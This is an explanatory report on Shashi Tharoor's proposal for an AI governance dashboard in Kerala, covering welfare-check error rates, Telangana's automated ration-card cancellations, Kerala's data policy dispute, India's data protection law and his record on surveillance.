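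Tharoor had dealt with the platforms before, when he chaired the parliamentary IT committee's inquiries into them. But his reported comments on the fakes don't offer a theory of misinformation and democracy. In them, he doesn't say how quickly platforms should act without a court order, who should decide that a political video is false, or whether he, a satirist himself, wants the full control over imitation that Justice Pushkarna's reasoning gives him.

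## AI in government, data protection and India's place in the world

Three months after going to court over AI fakes of himself, Tharoor proposed using AI throughout Kerala's government. Business Today reported the plan under his name on 8 August. The Hindu ran a lead opinion piece, "Kerala can become India's model AI governance State", whose web address appears in Shankar IAS Parliament's *Daily Mains Practice Question 10-08-2026* (2026), an exercise for civil service candidates. Vajiram & Ravi's *Daily Editorial Analysis 8 August 2026* (2026), another study aid, summarised the article. Neither study aid gives the article's author, but its arguments closely match the plan Business Today reported, including the complaint about fragmented data, delayed reporting and isolated decisions, so it is almost certainly Tharoor's. The summaries paraphrase the article, so they are better evidence of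 his proposals than of his wording.

### How the dashboard would work

Tharoor complains that Kerala's departments keep incompatible databases and review their work only quarterly or annually. By the time anyone notices a cost overrun or a group left out of a scheme, the problem is expensive to fix. Departments also affect each other in ways that none of them records. For example, new housing raises demand for electricity, and electricity prices affect what families can spend on food.

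His governance dashboard would work roughly like this:

1. Departments, public utilities and local governments feed live data into a shared system, while remaining responsible for their own records.
2. The system follows each programme from the budget through the release of funds and the work itself to the people who benefit.
3. Software looks for anomalies, such as rising costs or a stalled project. Software of this kind usually learns a normal pattern from past data and flags departures from it.
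4. Officials receive the alert and decide what to do, and a log records how the system reached it.

The last step is the vaguest. Tharoor wants the authorities to intervene early and ministers to keep strategic oversight without micromanaging, but neither Vajiram & Ravi nor SuperKalam mentions a deadline for responding to an alert or an official who must do so. Without those, an alert could go unread.

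In health, the system would track hospital capacity, medicine stocks, ambulance response and disease patterns. In energy, it would combine data on generation, distribution losses, subsidies, demand and rooftop solar power. Village and town councils could follow the progress of their projects and complaints. SuperKalam notes that the plan would build on digital systems already in village offices.

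The treasury would get a live view of its cash and the bills it has committed to pay. This is probably the easiest part to build, since it needs good bookkeeping more than AI. Disease surveillance is harder, because a jump in cases might be an outbreak or a clinic catching up on its data entry.

Tharoor also expects live data to change how officials behave. He argues that review meetings encourage them to explain failures after the event, and that an objective record would protect those who did their jobs. This seems right but incomplete, because officials who know that ministers are watching the data have a reason to make it look good, perhaps by recording unfinished projects as finished.

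### What the state was already doing

By 4 August Kerala's government had announced an AI-led overhaul of its administration, according to The Pioneer's *Kerala unveils AI-led governance overhaul to streamline administration, speed up public services* (2026). Residents will submit a document once, through the national service DigiLocker, and use it for several government services. A new cell will use AI to help revise the state secretariat's office manual. Kerala Kaumudi's *Reforming state governance* (2026) describes an order under which AI will help officials draft file notes and find old government orders. A separate scheme aims to cut the first stage of land acquisition from 18–24 months to three or four months.

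The closest match to Tharoor's dashboard is a new division in the chief secretary's office that monitors priority projects and budget promises. The state is also creating a register of development projects to stop departments duplicating work. Tharoor's plan is far broader, but the basic idea wasn't new to the government. Two months before his article, officials had told South First that real-time dashboards could make spending easier to track and that AI could predict shortages (*Kerala’s AI-driven governance and data policy spark privacy concerns*, 2026).

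On 30 September the state announced five digital projects, including services over WhatsApp and a platform that brings departments together, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026). The platform resembles what Tharoor had asked for, but nothing suggests that his article prompted it.

Tharoor's own emphasis had shifted since the spring. Tharoor (2026), in *What Kerala needs today*, an article for The Week in March, called for the state to scrap 75% of its "stifling regulations" and handle all approvals through a single "One Kerala Permit". AI came up as an industry for start-ups, with no mention of a dashboard. He described the bureaucracy then as "bloated and often obstructive". By August, strong institutions were among his reasons for thinking Kerala could lead the country. The state can't have reformed its bureaucracy in five months, but his alliance had won an election in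 between. (Partisanship can't be the whole explanation, since he had praised the previous government in 2025.)

The March proposals should probably come first. If approvals take months because the rules require too many of them, a dashboard will mainly show the delay. Tharoor made this point in his February column, carried by QOSHE: "We must not merely digitise inefficiency; we must redesign it."

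### When a welfare check is wrong

A mistaken alert could do the most harm in welfare. Tharoor wants the system to continuously compare lists of beneficiaries to find duplicates, people wrongly left out and money going to the wrong households.

PM-KISAN, a national scheme that pays farmers 6,000 rupees a year, had paid 29.92 billion rupees to more than 4.2 million ineligible farmers by July 2021, or about 7,000 rupees each, according to Governance Now's *India's states hold the data* (2026). The government then had to try to recover the money.

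Finding such people is harder than it sounds. Suppose a state pays a benefit to 1,000,000 people, 2% of whom are ineligible, and an automated check catches 90% of the ineligible people but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Eligible | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| Total | 47,400 | 952,600 | 1,000,000 |

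The check gives the right answer for nearly 97% of people, and a supplier could honestly advertise that figure. Yet 62% of the people it flags are actually eligible. Eligible people outnumber ineligible ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. If 10% of recipients were ineligible, the same check would flag 90,000 people correctly and 27,000 wrongly. With 2% ineligible, most flags would be right only if the error rate among eligible people fell below about 1.8%.

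How the state responds to an alert matters more than the software. If an alert only prompts an official to look, the state must carry out 47,400 enquiries, which is expensive but tolerable. If an alert stops the payment, 29,400 eligible people lose their benefit along with 18,000 ineligible people.

Something like this has happened in Telangana, another southern state. Its Samagra Vedika system linked records from different departments to determine who qualified for benefits, including subsidised food. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, found in an investigation published by Al Jazeera in January 2024 that the state had cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards without notice between 2014 and 2019, though the software did not cause every cancellation. Bismillah Bee lost her family's card because the system had recorded her husband, a rickshaw puller, as a car owner.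 It had apparently wrongly matched him with a man with a similar name.

The Supreme Court later ordered Telangana to check the cancellations in person. Officials had processed about 206,000 requests for review when they reported that some 15,500 of the households (7.5%) were eligible. That is a much better record than in the invented example. But only people who came forward got a review, so the rate may not hold for all 1.86 million cancelled cards. Even a few per cent of those would be tens of thousands of families.

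### Would Tharoor's safeguards help?

Tharoor says the state should own the system, a law should govern it and the legislature should oversee it. He says its data must comply with India's data protection law, auditors should be able to trace each alert through a log, and AI should support human judgement without replacing it.

Most of these safeguards would have helped an investigator in Telangana more than they would have helped Bee. A log can show why the system misclassified a rickshaw puller as a car owner, but only after someone complains and someone else checks the log. Human judgement is the most relevant safeguard, though a reviewer with thousands of alerts and a savings target may approve whatever the software recommends.

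The plan would be much safer if the state told recipients why the system had flagged them and kept paying them until an official had checked their case. It should also publish the share of alerts that turn out to be false. Neither summary of the article mentions any of these safeguards.

Tharoor's February column partly fills the gap. He wrote that when systems fail, a citizen must find "a willing ear and an effective remedy", and that a person who can't get into a government portal is "silently excluded". He also wanted clear, predictable systems to replace official discretion where possible, with room for humane judgement in exceptional situations. In the invented example, however, most of the flagged cases are mistaken, so officials could hardly treat them as exceptions.

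The same data would be much less dangerous if officials used it to find people who qualify for a benefit but don't receive it. A false alarm would then waste a visit without leaving anyone hungry. Tharoor includes wrongful exclusion among the problems he wants the dashboard to detect, and it would be a good place for Kerala to start.

Bad records would still undermine it. Joseph C. Mathew, who advised a former Kerala chief minister on IT, told South First that AI models "are only as fair as the data they are trained on" and could make old prejudices look like objective analysis. Governance Now lists standardising public data among the fixes states need before they can trust AI with governance. Tharoor's plan to connect incompatible databases makes that work more urgent, because an error in the transport department's records could then leave someone without food.

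### The dispute over Kerala's data

People in Kerala were already arguing about who should use citizens' data. The previous, communist-led government had drafted a State Data Policy, which became public in May 2026 during the change of government. It would let departments sell some government datasets to private companies with a senior committee's approval. Only anonymised data could be sold, and departments would share data with each other for free.

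Critics doubt that anonymised data would stay anonymous. An IT expert associated with Cyberdome, the Kerala police's cyber unit, told South First that transport patterns, land records and welfare data might each look harmless, but that a buyer who combined them could identify individuals. The expert also worried that departments would collect more data than they need once they could sell it. Mathew objected that people hand over information to get a particular service, so the government should not use it for anything else.

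In mid-June, departments were still reviewing the draft and the new government had not decided what to do with it. Tharoor is not known to have taken a side. His demand for state ownership addresses the fear that an outside company will control public data, but it wouldn't stop the state from selling the data itself. Fear of outside control was part of the 2020 row over Kerala's sharing of Covid data with the American firm Sprinklr.

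His dashboard would also bring together the kinds of records the expert warned about. Much of the risk is avoidable, because a health official needs to know only how many beds are free, and the treasury needs only totals. Only the welfare checks, and perhaps some checks on tax and property, need records of named individuals. Kerala could keep those records out of the rest of the system.

Tharoor warned in February, "Data governance must not become surveillance governance." In the same column, he said he wanted every citizen to be able to carry a single card, with a photograph and biometric details, to prove their identity in every situation. He thought Aadhaar, the national identity system, had promised this convenience but not fully delivered it. A single card would spare people a lot of queuing, but it would also help the state link everything it knows about them, and he did not explain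 how he would prevent that.

### His record on surveillance and data protection

Tharoor dealt with these questions more directly as chair of the parliamentary IT committee from 2019 to 2022, but the government kept the most important one, data protection, away from him. In December 2019, the government sent its Personal Data Protection Bill to a special joint committee, over Tharoor's objection that the bill belonged with his committee. He had introduced his own data privacy bill in 2018, but it had almost no chance of passing because Parliament has not passed a bill from anyone but a minister since 1970.

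In September 2020 the committee questioned Facebook's head in India, Ajit Mohan, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shielded a politician in the governing BJP from its hate speech rules. Nishikant Dubey, a BJP member of the committee, demanded Tharoor's removal as chair.

In July 2021 Tharoor called a committee meeting at which members expected to question officials about Pegasus, Israeli spyware that news organisations had linked to the phones of Indian journalists and politicians. BJP members came but refused to sign the attendance register, so the committee had no quorum. The officials stayed away.

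The committee got further with internet shutdowns, which Indian authorities often impose during unrest. In a December 2021 report, it asked the government to keep a central record of shutdowns and to define when one was proportionate. Nobody can judge whether shutdowns work without knowing how many there have been. Because a committee report is a joint document, its recommendations aren't all evidence of Tharoor's personal views.

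This record makes his concern about surveillance more credible than the February column alone would. It also shows the limits of the "legislative oversight" he wants for Kerala's dashboard, because a determined majority can stop a committee from hearing the officials it summons.

### The law his plan relies on

India passed a different law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023. The government issued detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations until May 2027 to meet most of their duties. When Tharoor wrote in August 2026 that government data must comply with data protection law, most of that law's requirements had not yet taken effect.

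They may not help welfare recipients much anyway. The Act lets the state reuse certain data to provide subsidies and benefits without asking for fresh consent. It requires personal data to be reasonably accurate when an organisation uses it to make a decision about someone, which would have been useful to Bee. But its rights to see and correct data mostly apply to data that people gave by consent, so a recipient flagged because of another department's records might not be able to use these rights. The Act also gives no general right to human review of automated decisions. Kerala would therefore need stronger rules than the national law to be the model it wants to be.

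The Act also widened the exemption for personal information under India's Right to Information Act, which citizens and journalists use to obtain government records. Tharoor complained in February that the right to information was increasingly constrained in practice. The algorithmic transparency he calls for depends partly on reversing this trend, because people outside government need records to discover that a system is making mistakes.

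India has no general AI law. In November 2025 the IT ministry published guidelines that relied on existing laws and voluntary measures. By October 2026, according to Madhyamam, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, thought the risks had made legislation necessary and promised a consultation paper within weeks. The rules on synthetic media are stricter, but they would not help someone who lost a pension because of a faulty check.

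Kerala's AI minister, Kunhalikutty, also wants the law to change. He said on 13 August that the aim was to support young people and start-ups with new ideas, ThePrint reported. This priority differs from Tharoor's safeguards but is compatible with them.

### Global rules and the Delhi summit

Tharoor spent 29 years at the UN but has said little about AI in international politics. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, and he is not known to have taken a position on either. He is also not known to have set out views on the AI rivalry between the United States and China, or on American restrictions on advanced chip exports.

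The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 is the main exception, but Tharoor's reported remarks there largely defended how India had run the event. The summit drew half a million people, its declaration had 91 signatories, and organisers collected more than 250,000 pledges of responsible AI development, a Guinness World Record. A commentary from Harvard's Ash Center criticised the emphasis on such numbers as more revealing than the numbers themselves, and compared the summit to the Winter Olympics, with countries competing on a scorecard. Tharoor's dismissal of "small errors" doesn't answer that criticism, because a perfectly organised summit could still have achieved very little.

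He has also not specified what India should seek on behalf of the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania. He came closest in his March article, which said Kerala should join the global supply chain "on our own terms", but he was writing about investment and jobs in general and did not say what those terms should be for AI.
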